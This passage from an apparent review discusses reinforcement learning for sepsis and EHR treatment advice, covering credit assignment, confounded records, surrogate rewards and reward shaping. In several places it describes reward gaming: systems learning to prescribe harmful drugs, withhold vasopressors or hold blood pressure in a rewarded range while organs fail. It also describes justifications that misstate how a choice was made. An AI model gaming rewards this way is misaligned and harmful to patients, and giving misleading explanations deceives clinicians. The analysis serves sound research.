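$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(G-b)\sum_t \sum_\ell \nabla \log \pi(w_{t,\ell})\right]$$

where $G$ is the final outcome, $b$ is a baseline, and $w_{t,\ell}$ is token $\ell$ of the advice at decision $t$. The factor $G-b$ is the same for every token. If the model writes 200 tokens for each of 13 decisions, all 2,600 share the credit when the patient survives. That includes the polite opening, and it includes a wrong dose that the nurse ignored. A claim-by-claim check at least has a chance of finding the wrong dose.

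Patient outcomes are also hard to use with GRPO, because it compares several answers to the same question. A patient can receive only one treatment, so the records have no outcomes for answers that recommend a different one.

A partial solution is to train a second model, called a critic, to predict the patient's chance of survival after each decision. If the predicted chance rises from 70% to 78% after a dose of fluid, the dose gets credit for the 8-point rise before the patient leaves hospital. But the critic learns from the same records, so confounding can bias its predictions too.

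Researchers also disagree about how long to wait before measuring survival. Komorowski and colleagues chose survival at 90 days because it is what matters to patients. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, prefer survival to the end of intensive care. They argue that penalizing a system for a death 60 days after discharge could teach it that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a mistake. A shorter wait reduces the effect of chance on the result, but it would count a patient who died at home a week after leaving intensive care as a success.

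### Rewards along the way

Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI Clinician to be rewarded for meeting short-term goals, such as keeping blood pressure at a safe level. This gives the system more feedback than one result per patient, but it brings back the problem of choosing a valid proxy. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival, and that experienced doctors warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

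The failed sepsis drug 546C88 supports caution about rewarding early outcomes. According to *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*, the drug significantly increased the share of patients whose shock had resolved within 72 hours but also raised the death rate. A system rewarded for resolving shock within 72 hours would have learned to prescribe it.

Another common choice is the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs, so sicker patients score higher. In its original version, a patient with untreated low blood pressure gets 1 point for circulation, while one on the vasopressor norepinephrine gets 3 or 4. Doctors designed the score to describe how ill patients are, and the rule makes sense for that because needing the drug is a bad sign. But a system rewarded for lowering the score could learn to withhold the drug from someone who needs it.

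Xu and colleagues warn about simple rules such as one point whenever blood pressure is between 70 and 80. Over ten blocks, a system could earn ten points by giving whatever doses kept the pressure in that range, even as the patient's organs failed. A better-behaved method gives each state $s$ a health score $\Phi(s)$ and rewards only the change:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount for time. If $\gamma$ is 1, these rewards add up to the final health score minus the first one. The system then gains nothing by raising blood pressure and letting it fall again, or by holding it steady for longer. Earlier researchers proved that adding such a term to a reward doesn't change which policy is best.

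That guarantee doesn't cover medR, which replaces the survival reward with the change in health score instead of adding the two. Xu and colleagues have a language model write many candidate reward functions, which also penalize heavier treatment and give less weight to old measurements. They choose among the candidates partly by how well the total reward correlates with survival and stable SOFA scores. The count of extra heartbeats used in the arrhythmia trial would have passed such a test. Policies trained with the chosen rewards scored 60% to 77% above clinicians on three intensive-care tasks, but this estimate again comes from reweighting old records.

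### Language models and health records

Recent projects that connect health-record outcomes to language models mostly train the models to predict those outcomes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models*, used a model that writes sequences of coded medical events instead of sentences. The model generates several possible futures from a patient's history, and GRPO rewards those that correctly include or exclude an event such as readmission within 30 days. For their smaller model, training raised the score for distinguishing readmitted patients from other patients to 0.746 from 0.739, where 0.5 is chance, and cut calibration error to 0.033 from 0.082.

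GRPO works here because the model's prediction doesn't affect the patient's recorded outcome, so the same outcome can be used to score every attempt. But a model can become very good at predicting death without learning how to prevent it.

*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) comes closer to treatment advice. It trains Qwen3-32B on liver cancer cases, with rewards for predicting survival and for following guidelines. The model is rewarded for choosing a treatment that agrees with a guideline, whether or not the treatment helps patients live longer. *EHR-R1* (2025) also applies GRPO to health records, but rewards correct answers to set tasks and the right format.

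Pei and colleagues use patient survival to choose treatments, but not to train the language model. Their model, based on Qwen3-4B, learns to imitate doctors' choices among 25 dose combinations, and a separate critic learns from survival records. At each decision, the language model generates eight options, and the system generally picks the one the critic scores highest. If doctors would choose a dose 10% of the time and the critic ranks it first, the system picks it 57% of the time. The system never picks a dose that has zero probability under the language model.

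On 500 test patients, they estimated that this policy's value was 0.214 higher than the doctors', on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. Ignoring the discount for time, that would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where 15 per 100 died. A benefit that large is hard to believe. Pei and colleagues found that two estimation methods agreed, but both use the same records, so they would share any error caused by differences in how sick patients were that the records don't show.

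After the system has chosen a dose, another copy of the language model writes a justification for the clinician. Pei and colleagues caution that this text does not describe how the system made the choice, but a clinician could easily assume it does, especially if the text is fluent.

None of these projects trains a language model to give treatment advice by rewarding it when patients do better. The obstacles are that researchers can't observe how the same patient would have done under different advice, and that it is hard to determine how much a given piece of advice contributed to the outcome. A larger model would not remove either obstacle.

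### The limit on trial and error

Reinforcement learning normally fills in missing outcomes by trying different actions and observing the results. A chess program can lose a million games this way without harming anyone, but a program learning to treat sepsis would have to give some patients doses that turned out to be harmful, which Jeter and colleagues call "patently unethical".

Randomized trials allow a limited form of exploration. Researchers compare treatments when doctors don't know which is better. In sepsis, for example, trials have not settled whether doctors should give fluids generously or sparingly at the start. Researchers get consent and set rules for stopping the trial if patients come to harm, as patients did in the arrhythmia trial.

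Random assignment would also fix much of what is wrong with the old records. Sicker patients would no longer be more likely to receive one strategy. If researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of two whole strategies, about half of the records would match each strategy, compared with 1 in 1,000 when ten separate decisions are left to chance. The same approach could compare two rewards in the trial sketched above, but it could not supply a separate outcome for each of the many thousands of answers a language model produces during training.
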